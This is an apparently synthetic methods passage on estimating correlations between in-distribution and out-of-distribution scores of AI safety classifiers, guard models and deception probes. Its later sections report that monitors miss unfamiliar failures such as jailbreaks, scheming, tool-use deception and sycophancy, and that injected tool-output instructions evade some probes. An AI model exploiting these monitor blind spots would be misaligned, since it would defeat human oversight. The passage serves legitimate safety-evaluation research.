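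The effective number of independent models also depends on the question. Yang and Chen studied how much a developer gains by privately testing many variants of a model and publishing only the best, as Meta reportedly did with 27 variants of Llama 4. They calculate that, for this purpose, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how alike the variants are. That range doesn't apply to a correlation between ID and OOD scores.

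### What happens when a study ignores the dependence

Sellam and colleagues show how much a p-value can depend on what one resamples. They compared two ways to reduce gender bias in models that identify whom a pronoun refers to. One was to pretrain BERT from the start on text with many of the gendered pronouns swapped, and the other was to add some of this text only at the end of pretraining. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's gender associations for 60 occupations and real employment statistics. Using the altered text from the start lowered this correlation by 0.064 more than adding it at the end.

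| What they resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining runs and occupations | 0.132 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Pretraining runs only | 0.005 |

Resampling only the occupations makes the evidence look stronger, just as resampling only the test questions would in a study of safety classifiers. Resampling models alone isn't enough either if the test set is small, as the even lower value in the last row shows.

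They also trained five pronoun models on each pretraining run, which made 125 models for each method. They averaged the five results for each run, so the sample size stayed at 25 rather than rising to 125.

Counting pairs of models as data points can inflate the sample much more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. They measured differences in writing with a compression program, which can shrink two texts that share patterns more when it compresses them together than when it compresses them separately. Their 38 models form 703 pairs, but each model appears in 37 of them, so one unusual model affects 37 data points.

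They write each pair's value as an overall mean, plus an effect for each of the two models, plus an effect specific to the pair. If the model effects have variance σₐ² and the pair effects have variance σₑ², the average over all pairs of M models has variance

4σₐ²/M + σₑ² / (M(M − 1)/2).

The variance that comes from the models shrinks with the number of models, not the number of pairs. If the variance of a single model's effect equals the variance specific to a pair, the models account for two thirds of the variation between pairs. With 38 models, the true standard error is then five times what it would be if the 703 pairs were independent. A share of two thirds is realistic, since Tieman and Markou attribute between 61% and 85% of the variation in shared mistakes to the models.

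They therefore resample models, rebuild the pairs from each sample, and recalculate the correlation. In simulations with no true relation, their 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero only 3% of the time. In the real data, models that wrote differently tended to share fewer mistakes. The rank correlation averaged −0.216 across ten benchmarks after controlling for accuracy and for similarity of meaning.

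The headline interval for that average, −0.309 to −0.122, treats the ten benchmarks as the sample. Resampling the models instead gave an interval for each benchmark, and only four of the ten excluded zero. All ten estimates were negative, but they aren't independent because they came from the same 38 models. Some of the models are also closely related (two are configurations of GPT-5.6-Terra), and resampling single models doesn't account for that.

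### Three correlations from the same models

Another problem with pooling related models is that the correlation across all models can differ in sign from the correlation across families. In the table below, each of the five invented families now has a smaller and a larger classifier. The family averages are the same as before, but each larger model's ID accuracy is 6 points higher and its OOD accuracy 20 points lower than those of the smaller model in its family.

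| Family | Smaller model, ID | Smaller model, OOD | Larger model, ID | Larger model, OOD | Average ID | Average OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 71% | 87% | 51% | 84% | 61% |
| B | 84% | 76% | 90% | 56% | 87% | 66% |
| C | 87% | 74% | 93% | 54% | 90% | 64% |
| D | 90% | 83% | 96% | 63% | 93% | 73% |
| E | 92% | 88% | 98% | 68% | 95% | 78% |

These ten models have three different ID–OOD correlations.

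| Correlation | Value | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Between families (family averages) | 0.92 | Families with better ID scores tend to have better OOD scores |
| Within families (distance from the family average) | −1 | When a family's ID score improves from one model to the next, its OOD score falls |
| Pooled (all ten models) | −0.12 | Across this particular collection, ID and OOD scores are almost unrelated |

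A team choosing between developers needs the between-family correlation, which favors family E. To choose a model within E, it needs the within-family correlation, which favors the smaller model. If the team picked the model with the highest ID accuracy regardless of family, it would get E's larger model, which has an OOD accuracy of 68%, compared with 88% for the smaller one.

The pooled correlation is a mixture of the other two. If sx and sy are the shares of the variance in ID and OOD scores that lie between families in the data, then

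r(pooled) = √(sx · sy) · r(between) + √((1 − sx)(1 − sy)) · r(within).

Here sx is 0.64 and sy is 0.28, which gives 0.42 × 0.92 − 0.51 × 1 ≈ −0.12. If the larger models had only 4 points more ID accuracy and 8 points less OOD accuracy, the pooled correlation would be 0.45, while the other two correlations would stay the same. The pooled correlation therefore depends on which models developers happened to release, so it's a poor basis for a claim about families in general.

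### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to average the scores in each family and correlate the averages. This measures the between-family relationship directly, and the exact rank test still works. But it reduces 30 models to five points, so a Pearson correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant on a two-sided test.

Averages can also make OOD performance look more predictable than it is. In the ten-model example, the line through the family averages predicts their OOD accuracy fairly well, but each model is 10 points away from its family's average. A family's average also may not describe any current product. The five LlamaGuard models had very different scores on reasoning traces, and a team would use only one of them. Choosing one model per family by a fixed rule, such as the latest release, avoids this but discards the rest of the data.

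Another option is the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole families. A researcher with five families draws five times with repeats allowed, keeps all the models in each family drawn, and recalculates the correlation. This preserves the resemblance between models in the same family, but with only five families the intervals still tend to be too narrow, as with the ordinary bootstrap.

A hierarchical model uses all the scores and keeps the between-family and within-family relations apart. For model i in family j, it has the form

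OODᵢⱼ = a + b₁ · (average ID of family j) + b₂ · (IDᵢⱼ − average ID of family j) + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Here b₁ is the slope between families, b₂ is the slope within them, uⱼ is how far the whole family deviates from the line, and eᵢⱼ is how far the single model does. For the ten invented models, b₁ is 1.44 and b₂ is −3.33. This approach also handles families of unequal size, but it has to estimate the variance of uⱼ from only five values, one per family. Standard software sometimes estimates this variance as zero, which amounts to treating related classifiers as independent. A Bayesian prior can prevent that, but with five families the choice of prior may strongly affect the result.

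Linguists have a similar problem when they test whether languages that put the verb before the object also tend to have prepositions. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do both, but they descend from a common ancestor, so they aren't three independent confirmations. Linguists therefore sample one language per family or fit hierarchical models with a term for each family.

These methods work better for linguists because the world has well over a hundred language families. Languages also borrow from neighbours outside their family. Similarly, developers of language models train on many of the same web pages, and sometimes on text generated by another developer's model. A statistical term for each family doesn't capture either kind of borrowing.

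Economists with few clusters often use the wild cluster bootstrap. Applied to ID and OOD scores, it works as follows:

1. Fit a line to the scores with the slope forced to zero, and record each model's residual, its distance from that line.
2. Toss a coin for each family. On tails, flip the signs of all the residuals in that family.
3. Add the residuals back to the line to get a new set of OOD scores, and calculate the slope's t statistic, allowing for the families.
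4. Repeat this, and find the share of t statistics that are at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Five coins, one for each family, can land in only 2⁵ = 32 ways. Five heads give the real t statistic, and five tails give the same number with the opposite sign. At least two of the 32 results are therefore as extreme as the real one, so the two-sided p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625. With five families, this method can never give a significant result at the 5% level, even if the models fall exactly on a line.

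With twelve or fewer clusters, the usual remedy is to use six weights proposed by the economist Matthew Webb. A researcher multiplies each family's residuals by −√1.5, −1, −√0.5, √0.5, 1 or √1.5, chosen at random, instead of only keeping or flipping their signs. Five families then allow 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of weights, which removes the artificial floor on the p-value and lets it fall below 0.001. The data still contain only five families, however, and the method can be unreliable when some families are much larger than others, as is common in collections of released models.

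### When models within a family should count

There are good reasons not to reduce every family to a single point. Many claims are about differences within a family, such as whether OOD accuracy rises as a developer makes its model larger, and averaging over the sizes would discard the data needed to test this. Models in one family also share much of their recipe, so comparing them rules out many other explanations for the result.

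Sellam and colleagues show how useful this is. Before any treatment, the gender bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across their pretraining runs, a spread that could easily hide a treatment's effect. They compared each run with a further-trained version of itself and found that the correlation fell by 0.162 on average (p = 0.001). But all the runs used the same recipe, so this is strong evidence about that kind of BERT model and little evidence about other families. A safety study that tests only one family has the same limitation.

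The differences between models in the same family aren't just noise, either. Yax and colleagues found that their predictions correlated with the true scores within families, with an average correlation of 0.64. Some of these correlations were based on very few models, and some were small or negative, but on average the predictor did almost as well within families as across all of them.

Within-family data can also support the claim that ID performance predicts OOD performance. If a study has several models in each of five families, and the relation is positive within every family, it has found the same relation five times. This is better evidence than a single line through five averages, especially if all the families lie on the *same* line, but it isn't equivalent to 30 independent points. If the slope in each family were equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would have the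 same sign 1/16 of the time, which is also the smallest p-value the wild cluster bootstrap can give with five families.

The same line also has to hold across families, which a tight relation within one family doesn't guarantee. In Dünkel and colleagues' tests, for example, CLIP was far above the line through the five DeiT3 models.

### Where one family ends and another begins

Counting families also requires defining them, and their boundaries are often unclear. In the family tree that Yax and colleagues built for 111 open models and some closed ones, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models formed clear clusters. The Llama cluster contained smaller clusters for different versions and sizes, so a researcher could reasonably count Llama as one family or several. OPT, Pythia, Falcon and some GPT-3 models were mixed together, although they come from different developers. This may be partly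 because OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained on versions of the same web data, Common Crawl.

The best way to group classifiers depends on the shift. Grouping by base model makes sense if the shift tests knowledge from pretraining, such as whether a classifier can read a rare language. If the shift changes the definition of harmful content, grouping by developer is better, because developers write the labelling rules.

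How models are grouped into families can decide whether a result is significant. Suppose a researcher splits the 30 classifiers into ten families of three instead of five families of six, with both ICCs still at 0.9. The effective sample size rises from about 6 to 11, and the correlation needed for significance falls from 0.81 to 0.59. A correlation of 0.7 would be significant with ten families but not with five. Researchers should choose the grouping before they see the correlation, and also report the result under any other grouping that is about as reasonable.

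## Measurement noise, narrow score ranges and the definition of robustness

A study may find only a weak correlation between ID and OOD scores because the relation is weak, or because the study measured a strong relation badly, for example with a small test set or with models that are all about equally good. Counting the model families correctly doesn't show which explanation is right.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

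A test score is a model's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which questions are in the test. The observed ID and OOD scores are X = T + e and Y = U + f, where T and U are the true accuracies and e and f are the errors. If the errors are uncorrelated with the true accuracies and with each other, they don't change the covariance, so Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U). But they increase the variance of the scores, since Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(e), and likewise for Y.

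Reliability is the share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between models, Var(T)/Var(X). The standard deviation of X is therefore the standard deviation of T divided by the square root of the reliability, and the same goes for Y. Since a correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y).

Measurement noise shrinks the observed correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. This effect, called attenuation, can be severe for good classifiers. Suppose several families have ID accuracies near 0.90 on a test of 500 questions. The standard error of each accuracy is √(0.90 × 0.10/500), or 0.013. If the observed accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.015 across families, noise accounts for 0.00018 of the total variance of 0.000225, so the reliability is about 0.2. Even if true ID accuracy predicted OOD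 accuracy perfectly and the OOD scores had no noise, the expected correlation would be only √0.2, or 0.45.

A longer ID test reduces measurement noise. The table uses the same families, whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.0067, and varies only the number of ID questions.

| ID test questions | Standard error | Reliability | Correlation if the true relation is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
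| 100 | 0.030 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.013 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 8,000 | 0.003 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

These figures are somewhat too pessimistic when all the families answer the same questions, as they usually do, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers every family's score without affecting the differences between families. If the families' errors had a correlation of 0.50, as Yang and Chen found for models from different providers, half of the noise variance would cancel. The reliability with 500 questions would then be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and a perfect relation would give an observed correlation of about 0.77.

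### Why dividing by a small reliability misleads

The same formula can be used to correct an observed correlation for measurement noise, by dividing it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) does this for a correlation that involves the AUC of a language-model judge, and estimates each reliability by comparing scores from two halves of the data. The paper notes that the correction is exact only for Pearson correlations and makes the result more uncertain when reliabilities are low.

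The correction can produce a correlation above 1, which is impossible. If each of the five invented families had answered 500 ID and 500 OOD questions, the simple formula would give reliabilities of about 0.91 for both sets of scores. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.92 by 0.91 gives 1.01.

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) shows that the standard correction for unreliability can give much worse results when reliability is low. Li and Ni correlated two scores of how difficult an image is for a neural network to learn, separately within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The scores change when the network is retrained with a different random seed, so they estimated each score's reliability from two seeds. The corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1 in 70 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

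But the reliability is itself an estimate, and when it is small, small errors in it change the corrected correlation a lot. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.2 and the OOD reliability is 0.8. If the estimated ID reliability is 0.2, the corrected correlation is 0.5. If the estimate is 0.1, it's 0.71, and if the estimate is 0.02, it's 1.58.

Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error is still infinite under fairly general conditions, even with separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities. The squared corrected correlation is at least r²/(estimated reliability), and if that estimate can take any value just above zero, its reciprocal has an infinite mean. Cutting impossible values back to 1 or −1 makes the error finite but pulls the estimates towards the extremes.

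They propose instead correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities, which gives a smaller correction. They tested this rule in simulations where the true correlation was 0.4 and both reliabilities were 0.2. "Units" below are the individual data points in the correlation, which would be families in a study of families.

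| Units | Mean squared error, uncorrected | Mean squared error, Li and Ni's rule | How often the rule declined to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 12% |

The rule is safe but does almost nothing until there are hundreds of units. Studies of safety classifiers rarely have even 20 families.

Five families are too few to estimate a low reliability well. We can estimate the noise fairly well from the number of test questions, but we have only five values for estimating the spread between families. If the scores are normally distributed, an observed standard deviation of 0.015 is compatible with a true one from 0.009 to 0.043. In the worked case, the reliability could therefore be anything from zero to 0.9. It's better to report the uncorrected correlation next to the estimated reliabilities, and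 to add test questions, which are much easier to get than new families.

Noise can also inflate a correlation if the errors in the two scores are related. In Li and Ni's data, the errors of two scores from the same training run had a correlation of 0.28. In their simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the corrected estimate by 0.15. The same could happen in a study that compares training recipes but trains each only once, because a lucky run might do better on both the ID and OOD tests.

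### Lucky training runs

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured how much of the difference between training runs is luck. Jordan trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and split the test set into two halves. The quarter of runs with the best accuracy on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other half.

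Accuracy on the full test set had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points across runs. Jordan estimated that true accuracy, on unlimited data of the same kind, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. True differences between runs therefore made up only about 5% of the variance in test accuracy, a reliability of about 0.05. The ordinary standard error also overstated the variance between runs, by a factor of about 2.5, because all the runs answer the same questions and nearly all of them get the easy ones right.

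Jordan also trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of sketches. So the runs had real differences in OOD performance and almost none in ID performance.

ID accuracy explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on each shifted test set. Noise is only part of the reason. The observed ID accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, which implies a reliability of about 0.08, so a perfect relation could still have explained up to 8% of the variance. With 1,000 runs, 1% is easy to distinguish from 8%.

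These are repeated runs of one recipe, and model families differ in much more than random variation. Some recipes are also unstable enough for runs to differ on in-distribution data. When Jordan fine-tuned the larger version of BERT to recognise paraphrases, the observed standard deviation of accuracy was 2.24 points, and the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points.

### Errors that more questions don't remove

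Reliability only captures random errors. A scoring rule that makes the same mistake every time can look perfectly reliable and still ruin a correlation.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) ran into this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, when they tested five small language models from different developers on 500 multiple-choice science questions. With four ordinary prompts, the models averaged between 70.5% and 89.7%. With a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, they scored between 9.8% and 19.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scorer read only the first character of each response, and the responses to this prompt began with words like "Let" and "Looking".

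Karmakar and Chatterjee tried two ways to recover answers from the same responses. One searched the text for a stated answer. The other added "Final answer:" and made the model produce one letter. The correlations below are calculated from their published accuracies for the five models.

| Scoring rule for the reasoning prompt | Average accuracy | Pearson correlation with accuracy on ordinary prompts |
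|---|---|---|
| First character | 14.2% | −0.37 |
| Search for a stated answer | 75.5% | 0.09 |
| One forced letter | 80.8% | 0.84 |

The first row alone might mislead a reader into concluding that better models cope worse with a new prompt format. The 0.09 is also misleading. It is so low mainly because Qwen-2.5-7B often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, so the search found no answer. With five models, none of these correlations is precise, but the rows differ only in how the same models' reasoning was scored.

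Prompt format can also change which of two models scores higher. On another set of science questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples in the prompt and lost by 16.6 points with two. When they presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a chat, Llama's accuracy rose from 67% to 89%. A large drop on shifted data is a good reason to read some of the outputs before concluding that the drop is real.

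### Narrow ranges

A correlation can also be weak because the models have similar ID scores, even if the measurement is perfect. Suppose a large collection of models has an ID–OOD correlation of r, and a researcher tests only a group whose ID scores have u times the spread of the full collection. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation in that group is

u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

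A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.46 when the spread of scores shrinks to a quarter of the original, and to 0.20 when it shrinks to a tenth. More test questions can't restore the original correlation, because the scatter around the line consists of real differences between models.

Conversely, adding some very weak models can raise the correlation without making it easier to predict which of two good models will do better on shifted data. Two studies of the same relation can therefore report very different correlations if their models cover different ranges of scores. The slope of the line and the typical distance of models from it are easier to compare, since neither depends on the range in this way.

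The range also matters if the relation isn't a straight line. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training methods. It measured how well 21 OOD detection methods flagged images from unfamiliar categories, rather than OOD accuracy. The Spearman correlation between ID accuracy and detection was 0.38 for models up to the standard model's 76.19% accuracy, −0.08 for models above it, and 0.04 over the full range.

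This is a warning that one overall correlation can hide a rise followed by a slight fall, but it isn't direct evidence about OOD accuracy. Most of the models in the lower range were adversarially trained, so the pattern may come from the training method rather than from accuracy.

As with the DeiT3 models, the reported p-values overstate the evidence. Krumpl and colleagues give a p-value far below 0.001 even for the correlation of 0.04, which would have a p-value of about 0.8 among 56 independent points. They must therefore have counted the same 56 models many times.

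### Ceilings

The extreme case of a narrow range is a test on which several models get a perfect score. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes to detect deception from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes used either the difference between the class averages or logistic regression to compute a direction in the activations, and they combined the tokens of a response in different ways.

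The score was AUROC, the same measure as Fomin's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ID examples were unfinished factual statements from a model told to be either honest or deceptive. The two OOD sets were AI Liar, with 54 examples, and Roleplaying, with 742.

| Probe | ID | AI Liar | Roleplaying | Both OOD sets pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.696 |
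| Class averages, mean over tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.679 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.571 |
| Logistic regression, mean over tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.722 |
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.685 |

Three of the five probes have a perfect ID score, so ID score can't be used to rank them. Pooled OOD scores range from 0.679 to 0.722 for these three and from 0.571 to 0.722 for all five. The probe with the lowest ID score has the second-best pooled OOD score.

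The Pearson correlation between the ID and pooled OOD columns is not very informative. It is −0.17 with all five probes but rises to 0.96 without the first, because the ID scores of the other four differ by at most 0.004.

Bajwa and Poesio used the same five probe designs to detect high-stakes situations and sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. None of these probes reached a perfect ID score, and the ID–OOD correlations in the published scores are 0.73 and 0.81. This is consistent with a ceiling effect hiding a relation for deception, but the behaviours and shifts also differ. All the probes were applied to the same language model, so the five designs aren't independent families.

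A stricter measure can sometimes separate models near the ceiling. In the high-stakes ID test, the two best probes had AUROCs of 0.993 and 0.996. When Bajwa and Poesio allowed only 1% false alarms, those probes caught 86% and 94% of the high-stakes cases. They couldn't use this measure for deception, because that ID test had fewer than 100 honest examples. Probit and logit scales don't help with a perfect score, because both make it infinite. When neither approach works, the study needs a larger or harder ID test.

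### OOD accuracy, drop and residual

So far robustness has meant accuracy on shifted data. Some studies instead use the drop from ID to OOD accuracy, which can change the answer. In the invented dataset, ID accuracy has a correlation of 0.92 with OOD accuracy and −0.58 with the drop. The Fisher interval for the second correlation runs from −0.97 to 0.62, so that correlation could have either sign in the wider population.

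The minus sign isn't a reversal. It means that families with better ID accuracy tend to lose *less*. But whether the sign is positive or negative depends on the slope of the line, because the drop contains the ID score:

Cov(ID, ID − OOD) = Var(ID) − Cov(ID, OOD) = Var(ID) × (1 − b),

where b is the slope of the line that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy. If b is above 1, better ID models lose less. If it's below 1, they lose more, even if they have the best OOD accuracy as well.

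For the five invented families, b is 1.44 in raw accuracy but only 0.73 on the probit scale. So measuring the drop in probits instead of raw accuracy changes its correlation with ID performance from −0.58 to 0.73. The correlation between ID and OOD performance barely changes, from 0.92 to 0.95.

The drop can also be correlated with the ID score when ID and OOD scores are unrelated. In that case b is zero, and if the two scores are equally spread out, the correlation is 0.71. Noise in the ID score also creates a positive correlation, because a family that gets lucky on the ID test has both a higher ID score and a bigger drop. A researcher can remove this effect of luck by taking the ID score from one half of the ID test and calculating the drop from the other half, but both still depend on true ID accuracy.

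Effective robustness avoids the arithmetic link by using residuals, the distances from the fitted line.

| Family | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Drop (points) | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 61% | 23 | +0.9 |
| B | 87% | 66% | 21 | +1.6 |
| C | 90% | 64% | 26 | −4.7 |
| D | 93% | 73% | 20 | 0.0 |
| E | 95% | 78% | 17 | +2.1 |

Family A has the worst OOD accuracy but a better residual than family D, whose OOD accuracy is 12 points higher. Residuals also can't show whether ID performance predicts robustness, because in any dataset their correlation with ID accuracy is exactly zero across the points used to fit the line.

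Noise in the ID scores also distorts residuals by flattening the fitted line. If the true slope is 1.44 and the ID reliability is 0.2, the fitted slope will be about 0.29. A family whose true ID accuracy is 2 points above average should have an OOD accuracy about 2.9 points above average, but the fitted line predicts only 0.6. The family seems to have 2.3 points of extra robustness, but this difference comes entirely from the noise.

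Karmakar and Chatterjee use another definition of robustness, the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across four prompts. They compared this gap with model size, not ID accuracy, and found Spearman correlations from −0.24 to 0.47 on five benchmarks. They conclude that size is a poor guide to robustness. That's reasonable advice, but with only ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate relation could easily exist. A model can also have a small gap and low accuracy. Mistral-7B had the smallest gap of the ten on MMLU-Pro, 1.4 points, but answered only about 28% of the questions correctly.

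## What studies of safety classifiers and evaluators have found

Studies have found that most safety classifiers do worse on unfamiliar data, sometimes far worse. It is much less clear whether the classifiers' ranking changes. The studies that allow rankings to be compared cover few model families, and their results often depend on where each classifier's threshold is set or how its output is parsed.

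### Large falls in score

Fomin trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and three other language models. The Llama probe did as well on the official test splits of six datasets (an AUC of 0.997) as in cross-validation, but it did much worse when whole datasets were missing from its training data.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
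| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

All four probes scored at least eight points lower out of distribution (OOD) than in distribution (ID), so the drop isn't specific to Llama. Gemma ranks first both in and out of distribution, but Llama moves from last to second. The Pearson correlation between ID and OOD scores is −0.16 and the Spearman correlation is 0.32. Neither is very informative, because the cross-validation scores differ by at most 0.003 and, with only four models, the Fisher interval for the Pearson correlation runs from −0.97 to 0.95. These results support a claim about the level of OOD scores, but none of the four claims about their relation to ID scores.

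Scores on individual datasets vary even more. On InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of cases and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. Their cross-validation scores did not predict this difference.

Released guard models are harder to study in this way, because their developers train them on large safety datasets and test data labelled OOD may not be new to them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own. They excluded seven kinds of failure from their training set of about 85,000 labelled conversations and used them as OOD tests: jailbreaks, two kinds of deception about tool use, insecure code, scheming, extreme sycophancy, and attempts to control the user. They also had a language model check samples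 of the training data for these failures. It flagged few examples, most of them wrongly.

Feng and colleagues set each guard model's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe in-distribution conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flagged. A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B had a recall of 90.8% on familiar failures but averaged 31.3% on the seven unfamiliar kinds, including zero on insecure code. The paper's reported average of 38.8% also includes the familiar failures.

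### Six guard models with the same training data

Feng and colleagues trained six guard models on this data, three sizes from each of two families. This is the cleanest comparison of ID and OOD scores among these studies, because the ID test is in-distribution for every model and all six have the same false alarm rate on safe ID conversations. The table leaves out the separate results for tool deception and insecure code, where no guard model had recall above 3.1% and the models' ranking is mostly noise.

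| Guard model | ID recall | Average of seven OOD sets | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Sycophancy | Controlling the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 86.6% | 21.4% | 27.4% | 14.4% | 35.8% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 31.3% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 49.9% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.6% | 32.9% | 49.5% | 42.0% | 50.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.9% | 21.5% | 12.4% | 35.8% | 40.6% | 60.8% |
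| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8% | 24.0% | 26.5% | 19.1% | 44.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.6% | 28.5% | 32.0% | 24.8% | 55.7% | 86.3% |
| Spearman correlation with ID recall | | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The models rank in mostly the same order out of distribution as in distribution, even though their performance drops sharply. If the six models were independent, the exact two-sided p-value for the rank correlation of 0.94 would be 0.017. But they come from only two families, so they can't be treated as independent.

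It's fairer to shuffle the OOD scores only within each family, which can happen in 6 × 6 = 36 ways. Only one of these puts both families in perfect order, as the real data does, so the one-sided p-value is 1/36, or 0.028, and the two-sided value is 0.056. This is decent evidence that the relation is positive among sizes of the same model trained on the same data. It doesn't show that a third family would fall on the same line. Because ID recall and model size rise together, it also doesn't show that ID recall matters apart from size.

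The relation between in-distribution performance and out-of-distribution robustness depends on the shift. For example, the smallest Qwen guard model had the lowest in-distribution recall of all six models but beat both larger Qwen guard models on scheming.

Feng and colleagues also improved OOD recall while hardly changing ID recall. They added a second score to the guard model's own, measuring how far a conversation's internal activations are from those of safe training conversations (the Mahalanobis distance). They weighted the second score so that ID recall would not fall. For Gemma 2 9B, ID recall rose from 90.8% to 91.3% and average OOD recall from 31.3% to 38.1%. A line through the six guard models would predict an OOD gain of less than one point from that change in ID recall.

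The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, although it still flagged only 1% of ordinary harmless conversations. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data that define "familiar" reduced the Swahili rate to 7.6%. The ID scores therefore reflected neither the gain in recall nor the false alarms.

### Nine released guard models

Released guard models differ in their training data, and the evidence about how they rank is much less clear. Young (2025) tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts (91.0%) but only 33.8% on the new ones.

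Young gives separate public and new accuracies for nine of the ten. The last two columns below are estimates, explained after the table.

| Guard model | Developer | Public accuracy | New accuracy | Harmless prompts passed | Harmful public prompts caught (est.) | Harmful new prompts caught (est.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen AI | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% | 84% | 38% |
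| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | IBM | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Google | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | NVIDIA | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | Meta | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Google | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | IBM | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% | 50% | 49% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Meta | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% | 22% | 19% |

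The Spearman correlation between public and new accuracy is 0.10, with an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.8. Its interval, −0.61 to 0.72, is too wide to show that there is no relation. The Pearson correlation is 0.21, with an interval from −0.53 to 0.77.

Grouping the models by family is also inconclusive. Averaging each developer's guard models leaves six points, with a Spearman correlation of 0.26 (p = 0.66, interval −0.71 to 0.89). Grouping by base model, which puts NVIDIA's guard model with Meta's, leaves five points and raises the correlation to 0.50 (p = 0.45). All of these results are compatible with anything from a strong positive relation to a moderate negative one.

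Measurement noise isn't the main problem. With 145 new prompts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points, while the nine accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11. The simple formula for reliability gives 0.86, which would reduce a correlation by less than a tenth.

A bigger problem is that the two accuracies measure different things. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard model that flagged every prompt would be 62% accurate on the public set and 93% accurate on the new one.

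To compare the two sets on harmful prompts alone, we can estimate how many each guard model caught in each set. Young reports each model's accuracy on all harmless prompts. We assume this accuracy is the same in both sets and subtract the harmless prompts from the totals. Since only ten new prompts are harmless, a wrong assumption could change the last column by at most about seven points.

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell by 26 points, almost entirely because the mix of prompts was different. The share of harmful prompts it caught barely changed, from about 22% to about 19%. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, and its share fell from about 91% to about 30%.

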